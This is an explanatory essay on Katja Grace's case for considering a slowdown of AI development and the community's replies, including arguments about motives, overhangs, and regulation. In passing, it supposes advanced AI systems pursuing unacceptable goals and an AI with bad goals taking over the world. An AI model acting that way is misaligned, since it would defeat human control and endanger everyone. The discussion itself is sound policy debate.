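# Do people dismiss slowing AI because it suits them? Katja Grace's suggestion and the replies

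## What Grace wrote in December 2022

Slowing AI means deliberately delaying the development of advanced artificial intelligence, or holding back its most dangerous parts, so that people have more time to learn how to make it safe. For years, many of the people most worried about AI showed little interest in the idea. On 22 December 2022 Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, published a long essay about why, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace (2022) argued that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed slowing it without thinking it through. She suggested that they did so partly from motives that are no evidence against the idea, such as a dislike of conflict. Other writers have since made the stronger charge that the dismissal persists because it suits people who have jobs, money or friends at the companies building AI. Grace did not write that, though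 the two claims are easy to confuse.

The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, funders and writers who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. The AI labs are the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Capabilities research makes AI more powerful rather than safer. In 2022 the safety community and the labs were closer to being one social circle than to being the opponents an outsider might expect.

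### The "fossil fuel community"

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described that circle in an August 2022 post called "Why Not Slow AI Progress?". He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists all belonged to a single "fossil fuel community", with Exxon and Shell working on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". They would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. AI safety worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, and instead of fighting the AI companies, safety people kept founding them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The press greeted OpenAI as Elon Musk's attempt to keep AI from destroying the world. Anthropic began when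 some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to start a more careful company, and most of the $580 million it then raised came from rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping movements with a strong interest in AI risk.

Readers often asked Alexander why the movement did not fight the labs the way environmentalists fight oil companies. He thought hostile regulation could work and had effectively stopped genetically modified crops in the European Union and nuclear power in the United States. On Astral Codex Ten, he set out the reasons he had heard for not fighting the labs.

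One was the fear of losing a race. A campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt those that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the lead would pass to firms like Facebook that cared less about safety. Using dates he admitted to making up, he asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. Another was the difficulty of coordination. American rules do not bind China, and an agreement with China sounded very hard to get. When he said so to AI policy people, they asked whether it was harder than making a superintelligence safe, and he conceded the point. The last was the alliance with the labs themselves, which funded their safety teams well and gave them access to the latest models. Turning against the labs would put that at risk, and ordinary AI researchers might come to see the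 safety community the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He called the case for betraying the labs "pretty slim".

Funding, access and good relations are the sort of benefit the stronger charge is about. Alexander openly presented them as assets in the effort to prevent a catastrophe, and they may well have been. But the people who had them also enjoyed them. When an argument serves both the world and the people making it, an observer has trouble telling which of these is why people keep making it.

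Alexander did not oppose slowing AI. In September 2022 the podcaster Michaël Trazzi published an interview with Grace, part of it under the heading "Contra Scott Alexander". Alexander replied in a note about *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* that he was not sure she really disagreed with him, since he had meant to give an overview of opinions. By March 2023 people were citing him as an authority against slowing AI, and he wrote "I'm not against it" in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268* and asked them to stop.

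Grace used the interview to try out part of her reply. She began by doubting that there was an AI arms race in the usual sense, because winning an ordinary arms race does not destroy the winner. She also estimated the probability that AI destroys the world at roughly 7%. Some of the people around her gave much higher estimates, but her case for thinking about a slowdown did not depend on theirs.

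### What she asked for

The essay that followed in December is long and combative, but its request is modest. Grace had no strong view on whether anybody should try to slow AI research. She thought a sensible first guess was a strong "probably", and that the idea deserved a decent amount of thought before anyone dismissed it. In her experience, people usually answered "of course not" and then avoided the subject. In her tweet announcing the essay, she wrote that people had "like eighteen" reasons for dismissing the idea out of hand. peterhartree (2022) copied the tweet to a forum for effective altruists in *Katja Grace*.

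Grace defined slowing AI broadly. Her definition includes reducing the speed of progress in general, as a fall in funding would. It also includes moving effort away from the work that leads most directly to danger, for example if worry about very large models sent people and money to other projects. Finally, it includes halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which might mean permanently if a system is intrinsically unsafe.

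A definition this wide makes blanket dismissal hard to defend, since it means rejecting everything from a change in research priorities to a permanent ban. It also makes it harder to prove that the idea was neglected because, as Grace acknowledges, the safety community had discussed some of these measures under other names. People talked about "differential progress", which means advancing safer lines of work ahead of riskier ones. They thought about how labs might coordinate later, such as when deploying a dangerous system. Most agreed that one should not actively speed AI up. But she found no consideration of working to slow AI now, plainly described as such and without "wincing" from it.

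Grace wrote that perhaps her strongest view concerned ambition, and she illustrated it with a short dialogue. Some people say that AI might kill everyone, so they will design a godlike AI of perfect goodness. When others say this sounds extremely ambitious, they reply that it is important and that they are very smart. After a decade and a half, they give up. Someone then asks whether they might try to stop people from building the dangerous AI. They answer that this would involve coordinating a lot of people, and that they are not delusional.

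The dialogue is a caricature, but the complaint behind it is serious. People treated the enormous difficulty of technical alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems act as people intend, as a reason for enormous effort, but they treated the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason to stop talking about it. Grace claimed only that it was far from obvious that a slowdown would be much harder than building a safe superintelligence before anyone else builds an unsafe one, which is the point that Alexander's policy contacts had made to him. If people reject one very hard project because it is hard while devoting their careers to another, difficulty alone does not explain the choice, so it is reasonable to ask about their motives.

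### The eight motives

Grace first listed arguments against slowing AI. She took three from Alexander and had heard seven more elsewhere, including that a short delay would be futile and that regulators are ignorant. She then separately listed what she called "less endorsable or less altruistic or more silly motives". To be included, a motive only had to have come up once in conversation or seem to her to be going on.

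Grace began with the hope of living to see AI's benefits. Someone who believes that advanced AI will bring very long and happy lives has a personal stake in its coming soon. A delay would matter little to later generations, but people alive today might die just before those benefits arrive, so they may be tempted to aim for a future in which safe AI comes in time. Grace was not sure that anyone really has to choose between slowing AI and living longer. Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, already seemed able to help considerably with medicine and longevity, and might help more if effort moved there from general systems. She noted that others disagreed, and a person hoping for centuries of life may find better medical software a poor substitute. The wish to go on living is less silly than her label suggests, and most people would consider it legitimate, but it has no bearing on whether slowing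 AI would make a catastrophe less likely.

Grace next considers discomfort at siding with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s and whose name now stands for hostility to technology. People who deeply appreciate what technology has done for humanity can find it painful to resemble them even superficially. Grace answers that technologies differ, and that being pro-technology should mean wanting the good ones. If artificial general intelligence, a system with the broad abilities of a human mind, is highly likely to destroy the world, then refusing it is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks the danger is small, but she was writing to people who thought it was large.

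Grace did not rebut the appeal of the intellectual project. She wrote that understanding minds well enough to make new ones out of mathematics is deep and fascinating, and that it feels right to take part. As an illustration, she reproduced a tweet by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), who called the project "the greatest intellectual achievement of all time" and said its significance was beyond good and bad.

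Dislike of conflict is the motive that best fits Alexander's picture of a shared social world. Advocating slower AI means trying to impede someone else's project, which feels adversarial and seems to carry a heavier burden of proof than doing one's own work. Grace argued at length elsewhere in the essay that asking for caution does not betray AI researchers.

Several other entries look more like mistakes than motives. People hear "slow down AI", think of industrial sabotage or terrorism, and quickly drop the idea. Grace found this understandable, but pointed to less dramatic options, such as lobbying labs to agree on when they would pause the deployment of a model. People also assume that holding back a technology would be radical and unprecedented, and she answered with a list of technologies that caution has slowed, including human cloning. She also suspected that people thinking about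 AI risk generally treat any force above zero as overwhelming. By that reasoning, a delay that can't last forever is no delay at all, and a regulation that misses one dangerous project is worthless. She replied only that real things tend to come in finite quantities.

The last item is a near-taboo on the subject, an observation Grace credited to a pseudonymous writer called lc. A taboo would explain much of the silence, but Grace saw that the taboo itself needs explaining. She guessed that people feared looking uncooperative and thought of slowing AI as antisocial. Both ideas are already on the list, so the taboo explains less than it seems to.

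Not all of these eight items are accusations of motivated reasoning, which is letting what one wants to conclude bias how one weighs the evidence. Hoping for a longer life, loving the research and dreading a quarrel could all bias someone's judgment in that way. But a person can picture terrorists when someone mentions a slowdown while having nothing to gain from it, and a few good examples might be enough to correct that impression.

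Grace was careful about how much she claimed. She had only a "one-person window" on a large community, and thought things might be different in Washington or in other conversations in Berkeley. She wrote that she might be unfair in saying that people habitually treat every force as overwhelming, and in accusing them of wincing. After finishing the list, she was not sure that any of it fully explained why the community had thought so little about slowing AI. She offered no survey of opinions or count of conversations, so the list is best read as hypotheses from a well-placed observer. She also had the impression that people moved toward her views over many months of arguing about this in person, which counts a little against a deep bias, since beliefs that rest on strong interests do not usually change so easily.

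### How far this is from the stronger charge

Grace's list of motives does not include the word "convenient" or mention salary or shares, and none of its eight items requires a connection to an AI lab. A retired schoolteacher with no ties to the labs could hope to live for centuries, hate arguments and think of saboteurs when slowing AI comes up. The stronger charge implies that people with jobs, money or friends at the labs will dismiss slowing AI more readily than equally informed people without such ties, which Grace's suggestion does not. Even that pattern would not show whether the ties had shaped people's views or resulted from them.

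Two other passages come closer to it. One discusses friendship with lab researchers. Grace reported the view that agitating for slower progress would betray good friends of the safety community, whose friendship is strategically valuable and lovely in itself, and she broke off to greet her own friends in capabilities research. So she did describe a social tie as part of the case against slowing AI, but she treated it as an argument that people made openly and that she could answer, rather than as a hidden interest.

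The other, headed "Safety from speed, clout from complicity", sets out arguments that faster progress might be safer, for instance because it would be smoother and bring fewer surprises. It also gives arguments for taking part in capabilities research, which is said to be good training for safety research and may put a careful person in the room where decisions get made. The text is much milder than its heading, the most pointed in the essay, which suggests an exposé of people who gain influence by helping to build something dangerous. Grace thought that nearly all of these arguments could go either way. She was most skeptical of the one about being in the room, because if the usual argument for AI risk is right and advanced systems will pursue unacceptable goals, the sentiments of whoever switches them on should matter very little. She felt the attraction anyway, and wrote that she would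 "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

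## The argument, premise by premise

Grace never set out her suggestion as a formal argument. Anyone who wants to test it has to put it in order first, and a fair reconstruction has five steps:

1. People worried about AI dismissed slowing it with little thought.
2. The reasons they gave do not justify so firm a dismissal.
3. Dismissing the idea spares them costs.
4. So the dismissal probably persists partly because it spares them those costs.
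5. So they should examine the idea afresh.

The first two premises and the conclusion are close to what Grace wrote. The middle is firmer than anything in her essay, since she was unsure how much her list of motives explained. "Costs" is also ambiguous. It could mean quarrels and a lost chance of a very long life, as in Grace's suggestion, or salaries and standing at the AI labs, which would make the argument a stronger charge that needs its own evidence.

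Even if all five steps are correct, the dismissal could still be true. Someone could accept them, spend six months on the question and end up convinced that slowing AI is hopeless.

The conclusion also barely depends on the claims about motive. If people rejected an idea hastily and for weak reasons, they should reconsider it whatever their motives were. The claims about motive add a warning that the same bias might affect the second look, because people who had a stake in the answer still have it.

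One can object that nobody has time to reopen every question they have a stake in. A mathematician working on alignment may reasonably leave politics to people who are better at it. But this objection is weaker for a community, because only a few of its members need to reexamine the question.

### Did people really dismiss it without thinking?

The evidence for this is mostly recollection. Grace reported her own conversations. Another writer, who had urged a slowdown in *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, recalled a year later that most people had thought it impossible or undesirable. The writer thought some of their reasons were good, but that many looked "pretty dumb" in hindsight. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with people in the field, lists too little independent thought among the mistakes interviewees most often saw in their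 own movement. The interviewees did not agree on what the mistakes were, though, and a general complaint about independent thought does not show that people failed to think about slowing AI in particular.

There is some evidence against the near-taboo that Grace credited lc, a pseudonymous writer, with noticing. *Slowing Down AI*, a topic page that collects forum posts, includes one that lc published in April 2022, eight months before Grace's essay. It has 687 points from readers and 138 comments, while her essay has 558 points and 182 comments. Readers can keep voting for years, so these totals don't measure opinion in spring 2022, but such a high score would be surprising if the subject were nearly taboo. Grace partly concedes this when she writes that the neglect had "lately" come to seem an error to a bunch of other people too. Her claim therefore fits the years before 2022 better than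 2022 itself.

A quick "no" can also rest on careful thinking done earlier, as when an engineer rejects a perpetual motion machine in five seconds. Grace cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who had argued in print that if the careful labs stopped, a less careful one would destroy the world soon afterwards. People who had read him and agreed may have sounded thoughtless only because they didn't repeat his reasoning.

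### The friend who will not go to the beach

Grace shows that the reasons were too weak for the verdict by comparing how two friends respond to a proposed trip to the beach. One says "hell yes" and makes it happen despite having no towels, transport or even a beach. The other has everything the trip requires but mentions that a package is coming, that it might be windy and that their jacket needs washing, and by the time these problems are solved it is nearly dinner time.

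The obvious inference is that this friend doesn't want to go. Grace allows that this is sometimes the main reason, but she also sees a broader difference between people who look for ways to make things happen and people who look for reasons they can't. She calls the second approach a "can't do attitude" and says she met it whenever she brought up slowing AI. If Yudkowsky had taken the same attitude to technical safety in 2005, she writes, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

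The story is persuasive because people's objections keep changing while their answer stays the same. But someone with ten good reasons would also move on to the next one when the last was refuted. The two cases differ in whether the person becomes less confident as their objections are refuted. By Grace's own account, many of the people she argued with became less confident.

The double standard also has an innocent explanation. Researchers can work on alignment by themselves, and they make no enemies if they fail. A slowdown needs the consent of many people, some of them hostile, and a botched campaign could make things worse. The early safety community also attracted people who were good at mathematics and programming, but few who were good at politics. People with technical skills might well choose to work on alignment even if they judged both projects equally hard.

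This explains why somebody would *work* on alignment, but it explains less well why they would not *think* about the alternative, which takes an afternoon and antagonizes nobody. Grace argues that the less thought people have given a question, the more they should stick to what looks good on most views of the world. She compares their position to that of someone who has just had the idea of taking out a large loan for a fancy car. Slowing a dangerous technology seemed to her to meet this standard, while racing to build it seemed a clever plan that would be terrible if the theory behind it were wrong.

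A commenter on her essay replied that people close to the US government would sort these the other way round. To them, staying ahead of China is plainly good, and extinction by AI is the exotic theory. This is a fair objection to using her rule in Washington, but it matters less for the people she was addressing, who already believed in the danger.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* offers an example of a proportionate verdict. It finds a strong case for building "the brakes", meaning the ability to hold AI back when safety requires it, but treats whether particular forms of restraint are feasible and desirable as the hard questions. It is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though still fairly pessimistic about both. Unlike a flat "of course not", this verdict allows for more doubt about some measures than others.

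*We can prevent progress* reuses Grace's list of technologies that caution has held back. It also answers the objection that rules on drug trials don't really count, since regulators aim for safety and the slowness is a side effect. The reply is that, in that case, a rule that let AI advance only as fast as it safely could "would also do for AI". Some may still doubt that AI is enough like drugs or cloning for the precedents to apply, but the precedents do count against treating restraint as unthinkable.

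### Friends at the labs

Dismissing a slowdown plausibly spares people some kinds of trouble, but not all. People who think that AI may kill everyone lose a source of hope if they also think that nobody can delay it. Friendship with lab researchers is the interesting case, because the risk of straining those friendships is both a personal reason to dismiss a slowdown and an argument against pursuing one.

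Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who has a fellowship at Astera and does not work at an AI lab. In a passage Grace quotes, he predicted that attempts to slow research through regulation would fail because nearly everyone likes technology, jobs and cures for diseases. He also thought such attempts would be "massively counterproductive", since AI researchers would come to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Elsewhere he describes a safety advocate and a capabilities researcher cursing each other after the advocate accuses the researcher of hastening the apocalypse.

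The risk of angering lab researchers is a good strategic reason to avoid a campaign. If safety methods are useless until the labs adopt them, the goodwill of the people who work there matters a lot. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* makes a related argument, that promoting enmity leads to conflict and conflict to catastrophe. But losing friends also hurts, so the same risk gives people a personal motive for not wanting a campaign.

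So nobody can sort considerations into reasons and motives just by reading a list of them. That requires knowing whether a person would still oppose a campaign if the anger did no strategic harm, or if the angry people were strangers, and often the person doesn't know either. Byrnes did at least give his reason openly, so that others could dispute it.

Grace did dispute it, mainly by arguing that urging caution is cooperative. AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many agree that the risk is serious. She cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%. Pressing such people to be careful helps them get something they want. She adds that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else, so asking them to slow down doesn't deprive them of anything they were entitled to.

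She also objected to the word "defecting", which game theorists use for a player who breaks with a partner for private gain. The labs might react badly to a campaign for slower progress, but she said the honest wording for that concern is "we might get punished", not "we shouldn't defect". That wording is a forecast rather than a moral prohibition, so people can ask how likely the punishment is, how bad it would be and whether a slowdown would be worth it. Grace also worried that calling something a betrayal makes it one, as when someone refers to every evening with friends as "cheating on my partner".

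Finally, she asked who "we" are. Even if a campaign by the safety community would betray its friends, plenty of people outside the community also have a stake in not dying, and they could campaign without betraying anybody. So the friendship argument gives some people a reason to stay in the background, but it doesn't justify anyone in dismissing the whole idea of slowing AI.

This seems right, but angry researchers may not care who organized the protest. If outsiders borrow the safety community's arguments, the labs may blame the community. Grace also admits that her case would be more complicated if the researchers were confident that they would not destroy the world. Alienating the labs therefore remains a real drawback, though people may give it too much weight because they dread it.

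### From having a motive to acting on it

Showing that a belief is comfortable does not show that people hold it for comfort. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) gave an influential account of how wanting to believe something could lead people to believe it. She argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. Their bias affects which memories they draw on to build that case. A student who hopes to do well at university, for example, recalls past successes more readily than failures, and doesn't notice that a different hope would have brought up different memories.

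If Kunda is right, motivated reasoners will be sincere, and clever ones will have good arguments. That makes a charge of motivated reasoning hard to rebut, but also hard to prove. She reports that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted all of the supposed evidence for self-serving reasoning without appealing to motives, because people's earlier beliefs and expectations could produce the same conclusions. Similarly, someone who has spent years reading about failed treaties will expect a treaty to slow AI to fail too, without wanting it to.

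Selection can also produce the pattern. If people who already think a slowdown is hopeless are more willing to join AI labs, lab staff will hold that view more often than outsiders do, even if working there changes no one's mind. A survey taken at a single point in time can't separate the two explanations. It would help to know what people believed before they joined, and whether their views changed afterwards or when they left.

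Effective altruists have warned each other since 2016 about a separate problem, which they call "surprising and suspicious convergence". In the usual example, an opera lover argues that donating to the opera is the best way to support the arts, then learns that his listener cares about human welfare and says the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but the best option by one standard is rarely the best by a quite different one, particularly when there are many options, so the coincidence is a reason to check. The same concern applies to someone who loves building AI, comes to believe that AI may kill everyone, and decides that the best response is to keep building it. It would be much less surprising if such work were only *useful* for safety.

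None of these diagnoses shows that the person is wrong. In a 1941 essay that Futility Closet (2023) excerpts, C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he became so silly, without first checking his argument. Lewis imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes that he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, others have to check his arithmetic, not study his psychology. If the arithmetic is wrong, they can then ask what led him astray.

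This charge applies to a critic who concludes that someone is wrong about slowing AI just because he has friends at OpenAI, but it mostly doesn't apply to Grace, who spends far more of her essay on the arguments than on the motives.

A forum discussion of OpenAI's plans shows how to separate whether an argument is self-serving from whether it is sound. One commenter reconstructed the company's case for continuing. If progress stopped, unused computing power would pile up (an overhang), and human-level AI might then arrive suddenly, with little public debate or safety work. Language models might also be easier to align than whatever replaced them. The commenter called this logic "obviously self-serving, but actually pretty solid". These judgments are compatible, because self-serving logic is worth checking and can still hold up, as this commenter found.

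Another participant found the argument less solid and suggested testing good faith by asking whether OpenAI was rapidly scaling up anything besides capabilities. This test is sensible because people who believe an argument should also be acting on its inconvenient implications.

### How much to discount an interested expert

Working through the sum is good advice when a calculation can settle the question. Nobody can calculate whether a global slowdown is feasible, so most people rely partly on experts, and then it matters whether those experts have a stake in the answer.

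Suppose a listener thinks a slowdown is equally likely to be feasible or infeasible. Out of 200 possible worlds, it is then feasible in 100 and infeasible in 100. A neutral expert says "infeasible" in 90 of the worlds where a slowdown is infeasible and in 20 of the worlds where it is feasible. The listener hears "infeasible" in 110 worlds, and the expert is right in 90 of them, or about 82%.

Suppose an expert who would find a slowdown unwelcome says "infeasible" in 95 of the worlds where a slowdown is infeasible and in 70 of those where it is feasible. The listener hears the claim in 165 worlds, and it is true in 95 of them, or about 58%.

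The interested expert's word is much weaker evidence, but it still moves the listener up from 50%. To justify moving down, the expert would have to say "infeasible" more often when it is false than when it is true, and bias alone would not cause that. So "they would say that, wouldn't they?" is a reason to discount the claim, but never by itself a reason to believe the opposite.

On the same numbers, if the interested expert speaks against their own interest and says "feasible", the chance that a slowdown is infeasible drops to about 14%, nearly as low as the 11% that would follow if the neutral expert said so. Five interested experts who had reached their views independently would together count for about as much as one neutral expert. But experts who go to the same parties, as Alexander described, have not reached their views independently, so five of them may count for little more than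 one interested expert.

The result depends almost entirely on the figure of 70. If the interested expert said "infeasible" in only 25 of the worlds where it was false, the listener would end up at 79%, and the interest would hardly matter. A critic who wants to discount what lab employees say needs evidence about how often they would say it even if it were false, and pointing out that they have an interest does not provide that. The arithmetic also applies only when the expert gives no arguments. Listeners can check arguments, though an interested expert may have left some out.

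Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias. In some of these, the effect appeared only if people knew about this requirement before they saw the evidence. If that carries over to slowing AI, newcomers who must defend their conclusions in public might examine the idea with less bias than people who made up their minds years ago.

### Slowdown advocates have motives too

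People who want to slow AI are not ideal judges either. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* describes how beliefs about how soon advanced AI would arrive had made its author's life significantly worse and intruded on nearly every choice. A year later, the author admitted to having felt quite emotional and thought about the topic less carefully at the time. Someone in that state badly needs delay to be possible, so the belief that it is possible would be convenient, whether or not it is true.

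According to C. S. Lewis, Bulverism tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", while we have reasons and not causes (quoted by a reader in the comments on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). Either side can easily make this mistake. One forum commenter suggested, as the less charitable reading, that safety groups want regulation because a cheap technical fix would threaten their funding. Someone replied that this did not follow, and that most of the safety people they knew had actual models of why the fix would stop working. That is the right kind of reply, and a lab employee with a model of why a slowdown would fail is entitled to make it too.

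Advocates also acquire allies. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a hostile account, points out that Hollywood unions oppose generative AI to protect jobs, and that some of the people worried about extinction favor "alliances of convenience" with such groups. Matthew Barnett (2022) had warned against such alliances in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, four days after Grace's essay came out. He argued that rules written for other purposes would fit the risk of extinction only "by coincidence", and that arbitrary limits on data could even keep useful material from alignment researchers. An advocate who allies with the unions and then concludes that limits on training data also protect well against extinction is in much the same position as the opera lover.

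## Replies: good reasons and other causes

Within a day, readers began replying to Grace's essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where many of the people she was describing spend their time. Some gave good reasons not to pursue slowing AI. Others agreed that people had neglected the idea, but proposed different causes for the neglect. A good reason can show that slowing AI is unwise, but it answers Grace's suggestion about motives only if people had already considered it before 2022, because a reason that someone first thought of in December 2022 can't explain why people were neglecting the idea years earlier.

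### Overhangs and careful companies

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had probably weighed his reasons for skepticism. He wrote down two major ones after reading only the introduction to a draft, so he evidently had them in mind already, and he added a personal one. Sharmake, a reader who slightly opposed slowing AI but agreed with many of Grace's particular arguments, later quoted all three in the forum discussion of her essay.

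Shah's first worry was that an overhang would build up during a slowdown, as chips got cheaper and researchers found ways to do more with each one. An AI with bad goals could then take over more easily. Shah compared this to the saying that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

Shah's argument is strong against pausing only the largest training runs but much weaker against limiting hardware. Grace's options included limiting the production and sale of chips, which would keep unused computing power from piling up. Seo Sanghyeon suggested under peterhartree's post that restraint in releasing models would reduce funding and so slow research. Miles Brundage, who also commented on the essay, replied that he thought computing had historically become cheaper because of general progress in chips and spending on video games, and that releases of the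 most powerful AI systems had contributed little. If Brundage was right, chips would keep improving even if developers held back releases, much as Shah feared.

Another commenter guessed, with little confidence, that banning training runs that cost more than $10 million would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) slightly sooner, because researchers would turn from building bigger models to inventing better algorithms. The commenter gave no estimate of the effect.

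Grace conceded part of this in a 2023 interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She agreed that slowing the visible consequences of AI without slowing the underlying progress could make things worse.

Shah also feared that rules would restrict the most careful companies most. The public might demand limits on computing for "AGI companies", and these would bind the firms with safety teams. Firms that dismissed the idea of AGI could avoid the limits by saying they were just building powerful tools. Shaming, which Alexander had worried about, doesn't work on the shameless, but a law can bind them too if legislators write it to cover anyone who uses a certain amount of computing power, whatever they call the product. So Shah's point is a serious warning about how to draft a law, but a weaker reason not to have one.

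By the time of the interview, people around Grace had a related concern that a pause might let rivals catch up with the leading company, which would otherwise be far enough ahead to stop voluntarily just before things got dangerous. She told Hear This Idea that this sounded like "a pretty doomy kind of scenario". She doubted that a company about to acquire world-changing power would choose the right moment to stop, or stop for long. She thought a six-month pause agreed in advance could easily be longer than any the leader would take on its own. She also called herself "definitely naive" about this.

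Shah said that his own reason, which he described as specific to him, was that he had limited time and preferred to spend it on alignment techniques. That is a good reason for one researcher to work on something else, but not a reason for anyone else to dismiss the idea of slowing AI.

Shah is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people worried about AI had not thought about slowing it. But he is only one person, and his answer was fuller than the "of course not" that Grace said she usually heard.

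### A year now or a year later

One commenter thought the question should be how to lay the groundwork for slowing AI later, when extra time would be most useful. They guessed that a year's delay once fairly advanced systems existed would help safety research perhaps ten times as much as a year's delay in 2022, because researchers could test their ideas on something like the systems they feared and would know better which kinds of AI mattered. They also thought companies and governments would be more willing to slow down after a frightening demonstration.

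The commenter raised the objection that researchers may need many successive years to discard bad theories and find better ones, which would make early years valuable too. They replied, from what they called a "very spotty" understanding of the history of science, that replacing a bad theory takes accumulated evidence as well as time. The figure of ten was not based on a calculation.

Suppose a year of delay later is still worth ten times as much as a year of delay now. Then preparation that raises the chance of that later delay by ten percentage points is worth as much as a certain year of delay now. This is a strong argument for preparing, which has to start with the thinking Grace was asking for. It doesn't support leaving the subject alone until the danger is obvious.

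Grace gave Hear This Idea two reasons for slowing down early. People who have slowed down once know that it can be done, and slowing down is easier before "particular people" stand to get "piles of money" the following year. Her interviewers worried that an early slowdown would use up public trust, as the boy who cried wolf did. She thought trust was more like a stake in a bet, and that those who had called for caution would end up with more trust if AI kept looking frightening.

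Grace's remark about money comes closest to the stronger charge, but it was about who would resist a slowdown once fortunes were at stake. She did not say that money had kept the safety community from considering one.

The commenter gave a respectable reason for the plans to coordinate later that Grace had noticed. But people also postpone tasks they would rather not do. The way to tell the difference is to check whether the people who plan to coordinate later are doing anything to prepare for it.

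### Was anybody else worried enough?

The longest exchange was about whether a slowdown had any support outside the safety community. One commenter argued that policymakers and AI researchers mostly found the risk too speculative to outweigh the benefits of rapid progress. As evidence, the commenter said that governments were not spending tens of billions of dollars on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, though they were already spending that much on subsidies for chip factories. Nor were leading researchers applying in huge numbers to work on safety.

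The commenter also expected little support from AI companies. Most of them spent virtually nothing on the risk, the commenter wrote, so it made little sense to ask them to give up profitable products because of it. They would more readily fund research that might demonstrate a problem, or let outsiders test their models. A strategy that assumed more support than existed would lead to the wrong recommendations.

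Others thought the public was more worried than this implied. One cited conversations with Uber drivers, but called them a terrible sample. By contrast, Jeroen_W commented on the forum copy of Grace's essay that his friends and family thought he was crazy. Even so, he had found Alexander's arguments against slowing AI convincing until Grace persuaded him otherwise, which fits her impression that people changed their minds when somebody argued with them.

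Slowing a technology may not require strong public feeling. A commenter pointed out that governments slowed genetically modified crops while fossil fuel production continued, even though opposition to the crops was weaker than concern about climate change. The commenter's explanation was that the whole economy uses fossil fuels and replacing them is expensive, whereas the crops were new and governments could restrict them at little immediate cost. If that is right, delaying AI may not be "more tractable later", because growing dependence on AI makes restraint harder even as frightening demonstrations make it easier.

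The skeptics' best example was gain-of-function research, which makes viruses and other pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The danger is obvious, the research has no obvious powerful backers, and governments were still funding it after a pandemic. Anyone who expects governments to handle AI sensibly ought to explain why they can't stop this research. One answer was that the United States had already gone to great trouble to keep advanced AI chips from China, and had done nothing on that scale about pathogens. This shows that governments take AI seriously. But a country that keeps chips from a rival wants to stay ahead, and may be even less willing to slow its own companies.

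The exchange is about whether a slowdown could work and barely addresses motive. Someone who had surveyed the politics in this much detail by 2015 and given up would have had a reason for dismissing the idea, but Grace complained that she rarely met anyone who had done this.

### Work under other names

Brundage doubted that slowing AI had been neglected enough to need an explanation. He thought Grace's examples were a mix of different things: reducing investment in computing, controlling access to it, moving people from capabilities research to safety, releasing models more cautiously, agreeing on best practices, and raising the alarm. "And many are happening already", he wrote under peterhartree's post. He preferred to reserve the phrase "slowing down AI" for reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, regardless of how anyone deploys them. He agreed that there was relatively little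 work on slowing AI in that narrower sense.

That is most of what Grace had claimed, since she had already set aside work done under other names. The remaining disagreement is over how much the name matters. The name hardly matters if labs adopt the same measure whether people call it a slowdown or a best practice. But people looking for best practices will probably ask how to release a model carefully, and are less likely to ask whether anyone should train it.

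Brundage also thought that safety was held back mainly by a shortage of good ideas and of people to carry them out. He thought the labs could show much more restraint without "significantly compromising lab interests", though he expected that this might change. In a comment on another post, Brundage disclosed that he worked at OpenAI, and his conclusion is a comfortable one for someone in that position. But the labs would have little motive to resist the improvements he identified, and those are worth making however he came to think of them.

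### Politics, careers and rules of thumb

Other commenters assumed the neglect was real and tried to explain it. One suspected that many people in AI safety were inexperienced and uncomfortable with politics, and very pessimistic about what governments can do. Such people tend to reason that they should stick to their comparative advantage, the work they do best relative to others, and that this isn't politics. The commenter thought they were probably right about their skills but wrong to rule out political work. When a field has spent thousands of hours on mathematics and almost none on politics, even a clumsy beginner at politics may add more than another mathematician.

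This explanation doesn't require people to be dishonest or to have a stake in the outcome. But it overlaps with Grace's list, since discomfort with politics is close to dislike of conflict.

Another commenter brought up fear. For some people, depending on where they worked, the commenter said, supporting the suppression of AI research was close to advocating treason: "Literal treason, with some people." They could lose their jobs, and certainly promotions, merely for associating with its advocates. The commenter meant this as a defense and called such misgivings sensible, but it is the plainest appeal to self-interest in the discussion and much closer to the stronger charge than anything on Grace's list.

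The claim came without an example. When somebody made a similar point about turning the AI industry into an enemy, another reader asked what would happen to a person who organized protests outside DeepMind, and whether the intelligence services would have them arrested or pay reporters to write mean articles. Fear for one's career would also explain silence better than it explains disbelief, because an employee who is afraid to speak may privately support a slowdown.

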